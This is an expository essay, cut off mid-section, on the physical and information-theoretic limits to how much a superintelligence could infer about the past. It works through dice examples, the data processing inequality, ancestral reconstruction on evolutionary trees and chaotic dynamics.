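# Limits on what a superintelligence could infer about the past

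## The claim that the past could be recovered, and how to test it

Retrodiction means inferring a past state of the world from present observations, whereas prediction means inferring a future one. Historians, geologists and detectives practise it. In astronomy it can be nearly as exact as prediction, because the same equations give a comet's past and future positions. Edmond Halley recognised that the comet of 1682 had also appeared in 1531 and 1607, so he could predict its return in 1758 or 1759. Counting back one more period from 1531 identifies the comet of 1456 as an earlier appearance.

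Some writers hold that only the reasoner's skill limits what can be inferred about the past. They argue that a burned book and the thoughts of someone who died a thousand years ago have both left traces, and that a sufficiently capable AI could use those traces to reconstruct the book or the thoughts. They have in mind a superintelligence, meaning an AI with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power that must still obey physical law. It cannot travel faster than light, and it learns about the world only by measuring it.

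The classic version of the idea dates from 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse all this. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". He added that the path of a molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. Laplace was explaining why human beings need probability, and he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described. He assumed that the intelligence had complete knowledge of the present, so his thought experiment leaves open how much of the past follows from the incomplete knowledge that any real investigator has.

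Others have wanted to put something like it into practice. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, held that humanity's "common task" was to physically resurrect all the dead by scientific means (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*). *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology* (Prisco, 2015) quotes his plan to direct "all the molecules and atoms of the external world" until the bodies of the fathers were whole again. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected superintelligent archaeologists to reconstruct long-dead people in "near-perfect detail", in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes and attacks. The physicist Frank Tipler expected computers in the far future to emulate every earlier state of the universe. More recently, Turchin and Chernyakov listed "computing the past" among the possible methods in *Classification of Technological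 Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, arguing that the universe never loses information.

### Four premises

*Quantum Archeology and the Resurrected You* (Cannon, 2011) gives a compact version of the argument, in which a historian of the far future samples enough of her present to know some portion of her past as precisely as she likes. The argument needs four premises.

1. Physical laws destroy no information: different pasts always lead to different presents.
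2. An investigator can collect enough of the present state.
3. The data collected single out one past, to the precision that matters.
4. A capable enough intelligence can do the computation.

The essay *Very accurate ancestor simulation*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is useful because it commits itself to nearly all of this. Information is indestructible, it argues, so the state of anyone's mind at any moment is retrievable, even after cremation: one would collect every particle of ash and gas and calculate backwards. (The essay credits the second law of thermodynamics with protecting information. That is a mistake. The second law concerns the growth of entropy, and the principle the essay needs is the reversibility of the microscopic laws.)

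The essay estimates that a general algorithm for reversing a quantum system, applied to the whole Earth, could run on into the heat death of the universe, so it looks for shortcuts. It also acknowledges that hydrogen and helium leak out of the atmosphere, that some space probes are gone for good, and that measuring the first particles disturbs all the others. The builders would therefore have to "fill in the blanks" in the data they collect. How accurately they could do this depends on how well the remaining data determine what is missing. The third premise is that the data do determine it, and the essay mostly takes that for granted.

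Each premise can fail on its own. Suppose someone rolled a die ten times yesterday, and an investigator today wants to know the results. If nature worked like a computer instruction that sets a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, two different sequences of rolls could lead to exactly the same present, and no measurement could tell them apart. As far as physicists know, nature does not work like that. But the information may still be out of reach, because light that bounced off the die and out through a window carries it away too fast for anything to catch. Or the investigator may collect everything within reach and find that it fits many sequences equally well. Or the data may be enough to determine the sequence, and the only difficulty is working it out, as when the person rolling wrote down the results in a cipher that nobody has broken.

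(Strictly, the conservation of information matters only to the version of the claim that covers everything. If physics did erase some information, a diary could still settle what its owner had for breakfast.)

A problem that is hard to compute can look the same as one where the data leave the answer open. Suppose the writer of the enciphered note disguised each roll by adding a secret random number from 0 to 5, wrapping from 6 back to 1, and never revealed those numbers. Every digit of the note is still legible. But for someone who has only the note, each of the 60,466,176 possible sequences of rolls is exactly as likely as it was before, because for each sequence there is one set of secret numbers that would have produced this note. A more intelligent reader would therefore do no better, though they might break an ordinary cipher, which would also look like ten meaningless digits.

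So greater intelligence bears directly on the fourth premise and at most indirectly on the others. A superintelligence would collect data that human investigators miss, because it would build better instruments and think of better places to look. But it could not bring back light that has left or make an irreversible law of nature reversible. A fair way to test the claim is to assume the superintelligence has unlimited computation and then ask whether the other premises hold for a given event. If the information survives and only skill is missing, the optimists are right about that event. But the information may survive and be impossible to collect, or the available data may fit more than one past however well anyone analyses them.

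### Ten rolls and a witness

A trace is any present feature of the world that depends on a past event. When a die rolls across a table, it warms the table very slightly and stirs the air. Both effects are traces, but nobody could work out the rolls from the air without knowing what an enormous number of other molecules had been doing. A record is a trace from which one can read the past event without measuring everything else, such as a list of the rolls in a notebook.

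Before looking at any evidence, an investigator gives each possible past a probability. These probabilities are the prior. The probabilities after taking the evidence into account are the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{past}\mid\text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{past})\,P(\text{past})}{P(\text{evidence})}$$

With a fair die and ten rolls there are $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ possible sequences, and the prior gives them all the same probability. Entropy measures the uncertainty in such a distribution. For a quantity $X$ whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$ it is

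$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. When $N$ possibilities are equally likely the formula reduces to $\log_2 N$. One roll therefore has an entropy of about 2.58 bits and ten rolls have about 25.8.

Now a witness turns up who watched the rolls but remembers only their sum. How much this helps depends on the sum.

| Sum remembered | Chance of that sum | Sequences that fit | Bits still missing |
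|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 60,466,176 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | about 1 in 1.1 million | 55 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700 | 85,228 | 16.4 |
| 35 | about 1 in 14 | 4,395,456 | 22.1 |

A sum of 10 gives everything away, since every roll must have been a one. But sums like that almost never happen, and the sums that usually happen are the uninformative ones. Averaging over all the sums, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the mutual information between the rolls and the testimony, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the present reduces uncertainty about the past:

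$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the sequence, $Y$ is the remembered sum, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the sequence once the sum is known. The mutual information is about 4.5 bits, which leaves about 21.4 bits of uncertainty about the sequence.

A superintelligence given the sum could name a sequence that fits, but this takes no special intelligence. If the sum was 35, the named sequence has a 1 in 4.4 million chance of being the true one, because every sequence that fits is equally likely. Averaged over all the sums, the best possible guesser succeeds about once in 1.2 million attempts, compared with once in 60 million without the witness. The odds are much better, but still too low to be useful in practice.

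The same evidence can be ample for one question about an event and nearly useless for another. The testimony settles whether the total was above 30, but it may be little help in determining whether the first roll was a six. With a sum of 35, the probability of a six falls from 16.7% to 15.7%, while with a sum of 58 it rises to 82%. This is why the third premise refers to the precision that matters.

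A superintelligence might also examine the die and discover that it is loaded, landing on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. The entropy of ten rolls then falls from 25.8 bits to 21.6 before the superintelligence hears from any witness. A better-informed reasoner can legitimately do better this way, because knowing how the world generally behaves sharpens its prior. Here that knowledge removes only 4.2 bits of uncertainty, but in other cases it removes all of it.

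### Recovery and plausible reconstruction

A reader who finds the word "libr–ry" on an old page, with a hole where the dash stands, can easily restore the *a*. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the missing letter would carry 4.7 bits of information, which the reader has apparently recovered from nothing.

For a reader who knows English, the other six letters already contained the information needed to recover the missing one. There are about eight billion strings of seven letters, but only some tens of thousands are English words, so the letters of a word constrain one another heavily. The mutual information between a missing letter and its neighbours is therefore high, though not always high enough to identify the letter. For example, "wa_er" could be *water*, *wafer*, *wager* or *waver*, and the reader needs wider context to choose, such as "a glass of" just before it.

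If one of ten rolls of a fair die is missing, the other nine give no information about it. Every sequence of rolls is equally likely, so someone who has read the nine is still missing the full 2.58 bits. Dice rolls have no patterns to learn, as a language does, so even a reader who knew everything about dice could not use the nine rolls to infer the tenth.

Most interesting cases lie between the letter and the die. In the online discussion *It is not possible to derive exact information from a decayed state*, one participant argued that a superintelligence might restore a moderately damaged brain for the same reason that software can sharpen a blurred photograph. Photographs are a very small subset of all possible images, and brains have regularities too. This is a good argument against the view that nothing missing can ever be restored. But the regularities that all photographs share can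 restore only the details they determine. If a blurred number plate is equally compatible with a 3 and an 8, software with a model of what digits look like will produce a sharp 3 or a sharp 8, and the sharpness is no evidence that the digit is correct.

Recovery finds what actually happened, whereas plausible reconstruction produces something that fits the surviving evidence. The two coincide when the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one past, as with "libr–ry", but even there the reader has assumed that the writer could spell. If the writer actually wrote "librery", the restored *a* is a plausible letter that was never on the page. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it would matter to a scholar studying the writer's spelling, because the general rule can't show how this writer spelled the word.

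Writers on the subject do not always distinguish recovering the past from inventing parts of it. Moravec did so in passing in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), where he supposed that future minds would replay human history sometimes accurately and sometimes "artistically enhanced", depending on their purposes. *Resurrection through simulation*, an essay that proposes simulating history under the constraint of all the surviving evidence, holds that partial success does not require full recovery, since a somewhat historical person is better than an invented one. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what is worth making, and it gives no reason to think that anyone ever had the simulated person's thoughts.

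*Resurrection is the Natural Consequence of Genealogy* (2010) makes a similar mistake. It imagines one historian after another giving a more detailed representation of the same dead person, and concludes that either this ends in a representation indistinguishable from the person or there is a hard limit to the detail that historians can ever reach. Detail is the wrong measure because it can be invented, as novelists do, so a portrait can become more detailed with every revision without becoming more accurate.

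Generating every possibility also doesn't help, because one still has to identify the true one. *Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* considers generating all possible human minds. A commenter compared this to Borges's Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. Finding the book one wants there is equivalent to writing it, the commenter argued, because either way one must determine which book it is. The same applies to the dice. An ordinary computer can list all 60,466,176 sequences in moments. The list certainly includes yesterday's rolls, but someone who has it still lacks the 25.8 bits needed to identify them.

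## How information about the past decays along chains and family trees

Suppose the witness to the ten die rolls tells a friend the sum, the friend tells a neighbour, and a superintelligence can interview only the neighbour. The sum carries about 4.5 bits of information about the rolls. However well the superintelligence conducts the interview, it can't get more than that from the neighbour, and it will get less if anyone misheard.

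The theorem behind this is the data processing inequality: no processing of data can increase the information they carry about their source. It concerns a causal chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which $X$ influences $Z$ only through $Y$, so that someone who already knew $Y$ would learn nothing more about $X$ from $Z$. For every such chain,

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)\quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z)\le I(Y;Z)$$

To see why, write the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly give about $X$ in two ways, depending on which of them one learns first:

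$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

$I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero by assumption and $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$. The other half of the theorem follows from the same argument with the chain reversed. The information about $X$ lost between $Y$ and $Z$ is exactly $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, which is how much more someone who knows the present state could learn about $X$ by seeing the intermediate state.

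A reasoner's thinking is also a link in the chain. Let $Y$ be all the evidence and $Z$ the conclusion a superintelligence draws from it. No method of analysis, including methods nobody has invented yet, can give $Z$ more information about $X$ than $Y$ contains. Discovering that the die is loaded does not break this rule, because that discovery is new evidence, obtained by examining the die.

The inequality assumes that $Y$ includes every route from $X$ to $Z$. If the person rolling also wrote the results in a notebook, a superintelligence that finds the notebook has all 25.8 bits, even though the neighbour never had more than 4.5. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, therefore call the inequality "chain internal". It doesn't imply that the present always holds more information about recent events than about older ones. An ancient ancestor with a hundred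 living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two.

Sober and Steel are cautious about using fossils to bypass the chain of descent. A fossil may belong to a relative of the ancestor rather than the ancestor itself, and fossils mostly preserve hard parts, seldom molecules or behaviour. Fossils also degrade, so each one is the end of another chain along which information is lost.

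### A bit that flips

Suppose a bit flips with probability 0.01 at each step. This is equivalent to replacing the bit with the result of a fresh coin toss with probability 0.02 at each step, because the toss matches the old value half the time. After even one replacement, the present bit is independent of the original. The chance of no replacement in $n$ steps is $0.98^n$, so the present bit matches the original with probability $(1+0.98^n)/2$.

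| Steps | Chance that the bit matches the original | Bits that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 68.2% | 0.098 |
| 100 | 56.6% | 0.013 |
| 200 | 50.9% | 0.0002 |

Nobody who has only the present bit can beat the percentages in the middle column. The information falls faster than the percentages might suggest, because once little is left, it is about $0.72 \times 0.98^{2n}$ bits, which is proportional to the square of $0.98^n$.

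Much more complicated systems behave the same way. By the Markov chain convergence theorem, the mutual information between a system's past and present states tends to zero as the time between them grows, if the system has finitely many states and meets four conditions. The conditions are that the probabilities of moving from one state to another stay constant, every state can be reached from every other, perhaps in several steps, the system does not cycle through its states with a fixed period, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on its current state. Sober and Steel add that the decay is exponential.

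The coin-toss picture also shows why the theorem holds. Under these conditions, there is some number of steps after which the system could be in any state, whatever state it started in. In each block of that many steps, there is a fixed probability that the final state is drawn independently of the state at the start of the block. After one such draw, the system's state no longer depends on where it originally started, and the probability that no such draw has happened shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. Probabilists call this argument coupling. Mossel and Steel (2018) use it in *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree that generated them?* to set limits on what DNA can reveal about ancestors.

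Information can survive indefinitely when one of the conditions for decay fails. If a switch flips at every step without exception, anyone who knows its present position and the number of steps can work out its original position. If a bit's chance of flipping starts at 0.01 and halves at every step, the bit will still match its original value about 98% of the time, however many steps pass. The chance of change may fall in a similar way when mud hardens around a footprint.

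The theorem also gives no date by which the past is lost. Sober and Steel point out that it concerns the long run, while life on Earth is only 3.8 billion years old. How much can still be inferred about an event depends on how fast information about it decays compared with the event's age, and that rate depends on the process.

### Which kinds of evolution destroy the most information

Sober and Steel compare five evolutionary processes in the Moran model, a standard model of a population of fixed size $N$. Each individual has trait A or trait B. At each step, one individual copies itself and one dies. If chance alone determines which ones, the population drifts. If an individual's trait affects its odds of reproducing or dying, there is selection.

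Suppose that every individual now has trait A. How strongly does this support the hypothesis that $i$ individuals had A at some past time, over the hypothesis that only $j$ did, where $i$ is larger than $j$? Sober and Steel use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. They follow the statistician Richard Royall in counting a ratio of 8 as the start of strong evidence. Without mutation, and after unlimited time, the ratio under drift is simply $i/j$. With selection of constant strength it is

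$$\frac{1-c^{\,i}}{1-c^{\,j}}$$

where $c$ is the fitness of B divided by the fitness of A. For a population of 100, with $i=95$ and $j=5$, their formulas give the following.

| Process | Support for "95 had A" over "5 had A" |
|---|---|
| Selection for whichever trait is in the majority | about $10^{23}$ to 1 |
| Selection against A ($c=1.1$) | about 14,000 to 1 |
| Drift | 19 to 1 |
| Selection for A ($c=0.9$) | 2.4 to 1 |
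| Selection for whichever trait is in the minority | almost exactly 1 to 1 |

(The first and last rows assume that a trait's fitness is exactly proportional to its own frequency, or to its rival's. This is very strong selection, and milder versions would give less extreme numbers. Sober and Steel's general ranking places selection for the majority trait and selection against A above drift, but the order of those two depends on the details.)

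When selection favours A, a population of all A is the likely outcome from almost any starting point, so finding one is weak evidence about the start. The outcome is even less informative when selection favours whichever trait is rarer, because the population moves towards an even mixture wherever it began, and by the time one trait takes over by luck, the starting point no longer matters. Selection for whichever trait is more common instead amplifies any initial lead.

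Charles Darwin had similarly noticed that shared traits are better evidence of common ancestry when they are useless or harmful. Whales and fish both have fins, but this is weak evidence, since fins are useful to anything that swims.

The ranking concerns a single observation, that trait A is found everywhere, and this is more likely under some of the five processes than others. With $c=1.1$, A spreads from five individuals to the whole population only about once in 22,600 times. Finding A everywhere is then very informative, as a remembered sum of 10 was about the dice, and it can be nearly as rare. So the table does not rank the processes by mutual information, which averages over everything an investigator might find.

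Without mutation, none of the five processes destroys the information completely, because a population that has become all A stays that way. If mutation lets both traits reappear, the convergence theorem applies and the information decays to zero under all five. Sober and Steel prove that their ranking still holds for long finite times if mutations are rare enough.

### Retrodiction entropy

Physicists have asked the same question about particles. Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, define the retrodiction entropy of an observed final state $\omega$ as the entropy of the posterior over the possible initial states $\alpha$:

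$$S_R(\omega)=-\sum_\alpha P(\alpha\mid\omega)\log P(\alpha\mid\omega)$$

For the dice this is the number of bits still missing after the witness has named a particular sum. Averaged over everything one might observe, it is the entropy $S_0$ of the prior minus the mutual information between the initial state $X_0$ and the final state $X_t$:

$$\langle S_R\rangle = S_0 - I(X_0;X_t)$$

It therefore reaches its maximum, $S_0$, when the observation is worthless. Rupprecht and Vural also connect it with thermodynamic entropy, by which they mean the uncertainty about the final state for someone who knows the initial one. Writing $\langle S_T\rangle$ for the average of this, and $S_t$ for the uncertainty about the final state for someone who knows only the prior, they find

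$$\langle S_R\rangle=\langle S_T\rangle-(S_t-S_0)$$

This holds for any process, in or out of equilibrium, because the total uncertainty about the initial and final states together is the same whether one learns the initial state first ($S_0+\langle S_T\rangle$) or the final state first ($S_t+\langle S_R\rangle$).

In equilibrium $S_t$ equals $S_0$, so the past is exactly as hard to infer as the future is to predict. For the flipping bit, about 0.987 bits are missing in either direction after 100 steps. Away from equilibrium, one is harder than the other. Marbles dropped at random places in a bowl all end up at the bottom, so their final positions are easy to predict but give almost no information about where they started.

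To see how quickly this happens, Rupprecht and Vural consider particles that random molecular collisions push about on flat ground, in a bowl and on a hill (strictly, three kinds of potential energy). The table gives the typical error in estimating a particle's starting position, for an investigator who measures its present position exactly and had no idea beforehand where it started. On flat ground, a particle typically moves about 1.4 units of distance in one unit of time. The bowl's slope divides a particle's distance from the centre by 2.72 in each unit of time, and the hill's slope multiplies it by the same factor.

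| Time elapsed | Flat | Bowl | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 22,000 | 1.00 |

On flat ground, the random pushes add up while the effect of the starting position stays the same, so the error in inferring that position grows slowly. In a bowl, the slope shrinks the effect of the starting position exponentially, until the latest pushes outweigh it. On a hill, the slope magnifies the effect of the starting position. It magnifies the early pushes almost as much, but later pushes have less time to grow, so the total error levels off.

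An investigator with some prior idea of the starting position can always use it, so the real error does not grow without limit. On flat ground and in a bowl, the retrodiction entropy rises until it equals that of the prior, and the observation no longer helps. This takes a long time on flat ground, where the entropy in one of Rupprecht and Vural's calculations is still 2.5% short of its limit after 1,000 time units. On a hill, the entropy levels off below that of the prior, so the present position always gives some information about the start.

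The hill in this calculation is endless, unlike real hills. After a stone rolls off a ridge and settles in a valley, we may still be able to tell which side of the ridge it started on, but its exact position in the valley soon stops depending on where on that side it started. Instability can still preserve some information about the past. Rupprecht and Vural found that a simple chaotic system, the logistic map, is easiest to retrodict right around the onset of chaos.

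### When the chain branches

After 200 steps, the flipping bit carries only 0.0002 bits of information about its original value. But if someone had made 13,000 copies at the start, and each had gone through its own 200 steps, a majority vote among them would recover the original value about 98% of the time. A large population of descendants might therefore preserve information about an ancestor that no single line of descent could.

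Descendants share ancestors, and an early mutation passes to everyone below it, so the descendants are not independent copies of the original. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) analyse the simplest case in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*. An ancestor has a trait with two equally likely states. Each individual has two offspring, and each offspring independently inherits the parent's state with probability $1-\varepsilon$ or gets the opposite state with probability $\varepsilon$. An investigator sees the states of all $2^n$ descendants in generation $n$ and knows the whole family tree and $\varepsilon$, but has no records from the generations in between.

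Each generation doubles the number of descendants. It also multiplies the information that each of them carries by roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, just as each step multiplied the flipping bit's information by about $0.98^2$. Together the descendants carry at most

$$\left[2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\right]^n\ \text{bits}$$

If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, the total shrinks toward zero over the generations. If it is above 1, the bound no longer limits anything, and Evans and colleagues prove that the ancestor's state remains partly recoverable after any number of generations. The quantity equals 1 when $\varepsilon=\tfrac12(1-1/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.146.

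Here are two flip probabilities on either side of this threshold, after 20 generations, when there are 1,048,576 descendants.

| | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Average majority in favour of the ancestor's state | 12,100 | 38 |
| Typical random variation in that majority | 13,700 | 1,500 |
| Success rate of the best possible guess | between 72% and 90% | below 53% |

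With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the million descendants in generation 20 together carry at most $0.72^{20}\approx0.0014$ bits about their ancestor. On average, those that match the ancestor outnumber those that don't by only 38, while chance alone produces majorities of 1,500 in either direction. After another 20 generations, a trillion descendants would together carry at most two millionths of a bit.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average majority is nearly as large as the random variation, and their ratio hardly changes as generations are added. Most of the variation comes from mutations near the top of the tree, which a large share of descendants inherit. This is also why the success rate never approaches 100%. If an investigator could look at the ancestor's two offspring directly, the best guess would be right 90% of the time. Everything that later generations inherit passes through those two,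 so by the data processing inequality, evidence from later generations can't do better.

Evans and colleagues prove the upper limit on the information by comparing the real tree with an imaginary one, in which every line of descent runs separately all the way from the ancestor. They show that someone who had the data from the separate lines could use them to generate data with exactly the statistics of the real tree. The real tree therefore can't be more informative than the separate lines, and separate lines carry at most the sum of what each carries alone. For the other half of the result they treat the tree as an electrical network whose branches have a higher resistance the further they are from the ancestor. If the total resistance from the ancestor to the latest generation is $R$, the best guess is right with probability at least

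$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{1+R}\right)$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the resistance never exceeds 1.29, which gives the 72% in the table at any depth. Above the threshold, the resistance grows without limit.

The threshold is called the Kesten–Stigum bound after two mathematicians who identified it in 1966 while studying how the numbers of different types fluctuate in a branching population, according to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022). In 1995 Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov proved that it is the true limit for a two-state trait on regular trees, and Evans and colleagues extended the proof to trees of any shape. In *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020), Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy proved, using only information theory, that reconstruction succeeds below the critical flip probability.

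A better method helps up to a point. Biologists often use parsimony, which means choosing the ancestral state that requires the fewest changes. On very large binary trees, parsimony stops working when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.125, while a simple majority vote works up to 0.146. (On a small tree with rare mutations, parsimony is the better of the two.) Between 0.125 and 0.146, a majority vote therefore recovers some information where parsimony recovers none. Beyond 0.146 no method works, even computing the exact posterior, which is the ideal method. Evans and colleagues found it "quite surprising" that a crude weighted vote has the same threshold as the ideal method.

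More descendants therefore help only if information passes down the tree faithfully enough, and the timing of the extra branches also matters. If every individual had ten offspring instead of two, the threshold would rise from 0.146 to 0.342. But an investigator can't change how often a family branched thousands of generations ago. In a tree with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and two offspring each, finding more living descendants only brings the investigator closer to the full million in the example, who together carry almost no information about their ancestor.

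### Traits with more than two states

Coin tosses help explain why the ancestor is lost at $\varepsilon=0.2$. A flip probability of 0.2 is equivalent to copying the parent faithfully with probability 0.6 and otherwise tossing a coin. After 20 generations, an average of $1.2^{20}\approx38$ of the million descendants have an unbroken line of faithful copying back to the ancestor. These account for the average majority of 38, but nothing distinguishes them from the roughly half a million others that have the same state by luck.

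Luck matters less if the trait has many possible states. Suppose the ancestor had one label out of billions, and an individual who fails to copy its parent gets a random label. Two descendants on different branches would almost never share a label by coincidence, so a match almost certainly means they inherited it from a common ancestor. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (Lee, 2026) shows that in the limit of very many labels, the ancestor's label is partly recoverable whenever each individual has, on average, more than one offspring that copies it faithfully. With two offspring per individual, the probability of faithful copying must therefore exceed 0.5, compared with 0.71 for a two-state trait.

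Even so, at a copying probability of 0.6, the unbroken lines all die out in 44% of family trees, and then no living descendant has any information about the ancestor's label. If the average number of faithful copies is 1 or less, the lines almost certainly all die out eventually. Lee also proves that misreading the descendants' labels makes no difference in the limit, even if most readings are wrong, as long as the tree is deep enough and the errors are spread over enough wrong labels.

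Between these extremes, the Kesten–Stigum bound is still the true limit for traits with three or four states if each individual has enough offspring. With five or more states, reconstruction is sometimes possible beyond the bound, and a more capable investigator has an advantage there. Mossel and Peres prove in *Information flow on trees* that, beyond the bound, the number of descendants in each state is useless as evidence about the ancestor in the long run, but that the full pattern of which descendants have which state may still be informative. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* also mentions conjectures linking the bound to the difficulty of computing the ancestor's state. That difficulty would not stop a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

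DNA has four letters, so coincidental matches are common. Mossel and Steel consider a simple model in which all changes between letters are equally likely, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Suppose a position in the genome changes about once in a million years, and an investigator wants to infer its letter in an ancestor that lived 10 million years ago. Data from a hundred living species would raise the best possible success rate to at most 25.02%, even if the investigator knew the family tree and the rate of change exactly.

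### How much data it takes to find the tree

Investigators usually have to infer the family tree as well, and they can combine many positions in the genome to do so. Specifying a tree for $n$ species takes on the order of $n\log n$ bits. If each position has two possible states, it supplies at most $n$ bits, one per species. So the number of positions needed grows at least as fast as $\log n$.

Prompted by a conjecture of Steel's, Mossel proves in *Phase Transitions in Phylogeny* that the same threshold of 0.146 determines whether this minimum is attainable for binary trees in which every species is the same number of branchings from the root. If the flip probability on each branch is below the threshold, a number of positions proportional to $\log n$ is enough. If it is above, the number has to grow as a power of $n$. For $\varepsilon=0.2$ the power is about 0.47, so a hundred times as many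 species require at least about nine times as many positions. Below the threshold, the same increase in species requires only a fixed number of extra positions.

The method that succeeds below the threshold groups the most similar species, estimates their ancestors' traits by majority vote, and then repeats the process as if those ancestors were living species. The votes stay reliable at every level, so errors do not build up.

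Mossel proves that every method fails above the threshold without the extra data. He supposes that the investigator already knows all the recent branchings and has only the oldest left to infer. The oldest branchings affect the living species only through the traits of the intermediate ancestors. Each position holds very little information about those traits, so by the data processing inequality it holds no more than that about the oldest branchings.

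This can make a deep branching impossible to determine in practice. Mossel and Steel consider four groups of 100 species each, which had already separated a billion years ago, and assume that each position changes once in 50 million years. They calculate that an even chance of determining how the four groups are related would require at least 700 million positions. Their calculation seems to count only 100 of the 400 species, and counting all of them gives about 160 million. A typical bacterial genome has a few million positions.

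Positions that change more slowly can preserve evidence for longer, and at one change in 500 million years, Mossel and Steel's formula sets no limit at all. But a position that seldom changes probably did not change between two ancient branchings, and if it didn't, it holds no evidence of their order. The number of positions needed grows with the inverse square of the amount of change in the shortest interval between branchings, so positions that change a tenth as often can require a hundred times as many.

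## Chaos and the number of possible pasts

Misheard testimony, flipped bits and random mutations destroy information by chance, but prediction fails in a chaotic system even without chance events. Two states that differ very slightly stay close for a while, then move apart until they have no more in common than two states picked at random. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

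The Lyapunov exponent, written $\lambda$, measures how quickly the states separate. If they start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after a time $t$ is typically

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Strictly, $\lambda$ is the average growth rate over a long time for differences that start infinitesimally small. Small differences grow if the exponent is positive and shrink if it is negative. A system with several variables has several exponents, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. The largest exponent usually determines how errors grow, because a random error almost always has some component in the corresponding direction.

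### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Suppose a forecaster measures the present with some initial error and can tolerate a larger error in the forecast. Setting $\delta(T)$ equal to the tolerance and solving for $T$ gives the time at which the forecast stops being good enough:

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{initial error}}\right)$$

If errors double every day, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per day. Measuring the present ten times more precisely then extends the forecast by $\ln 10/\ln 2$, or about 3.3 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 3.3 days, so a millionfold improvement adds only about 20 days.

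Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos limits what a superintelligence could forecast. They reply to Laplace that even if the exact present determines the exact future, approximate knowledge of the present does not allow even approximate predictions for long. Every instrument has finite precision, outside forces disturb every system, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. More computing power removes none of these limits, and better instruments extend the forecast only in proportion to the logarithm of their precision.

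A superintelligence could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, just as anyone can say what July is usually like without knowing the weather on a particular day. It might also find patterns that humans have missed. But in some chaotic systems, the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

For the weather, the formula overestimates how much time better measurement gains. Selz and Craig explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that errors as large as those in today's forecasts double in about a day, but tiny errors grow far faster, mainly in storm clouds. They ran a conventional physics-based model several times from almost identical starting states. In the most detailed version, the energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Each further improvement in measurement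 therefore extends the forecast by less, up to a limit of about two weeks.

George Craig's slides for a workshop at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, put the limit at 13 days, compared with 8.5 days for a perfect model with today's measurement errors. Reducing those errors to about a tenth of their current size would be enough to reach the limit, and a superintelligence would gain almost nothing from more accurate instruments than that.

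### When every past leads to a different present

The argument so far concerns the future. The equations of a reversible system work in both directions, so an investigator could measure the present and calculate backwards. The baker's map is a simple chaotic system on which to try this. It moves the points of a square roughly as a baker kneads dough: stretch the square to twice its width and half its height, cut it down the middle, and put the right half on top of the left. If $x$ is a point's horizontal position and $y$ its vertical position, both between 0 and 1, then

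$$(x,y)\to\begin{cases}(2x,\; y/2) & \text{if } x<\tfrac12\\[2pt] (2x-1,\;(y+1)/2) & \text{if } x\ge\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

In binary, each step moves the first digit of $x$ after the point to the front of $y$. For example, $x=0.01011\ldots$ and $y=0.110\ldots$ become $x=0.1011\ldots$ and $y=0.0110\ldots$. Moving the digit back undoes the step, so two different pasts never lead to the same present.

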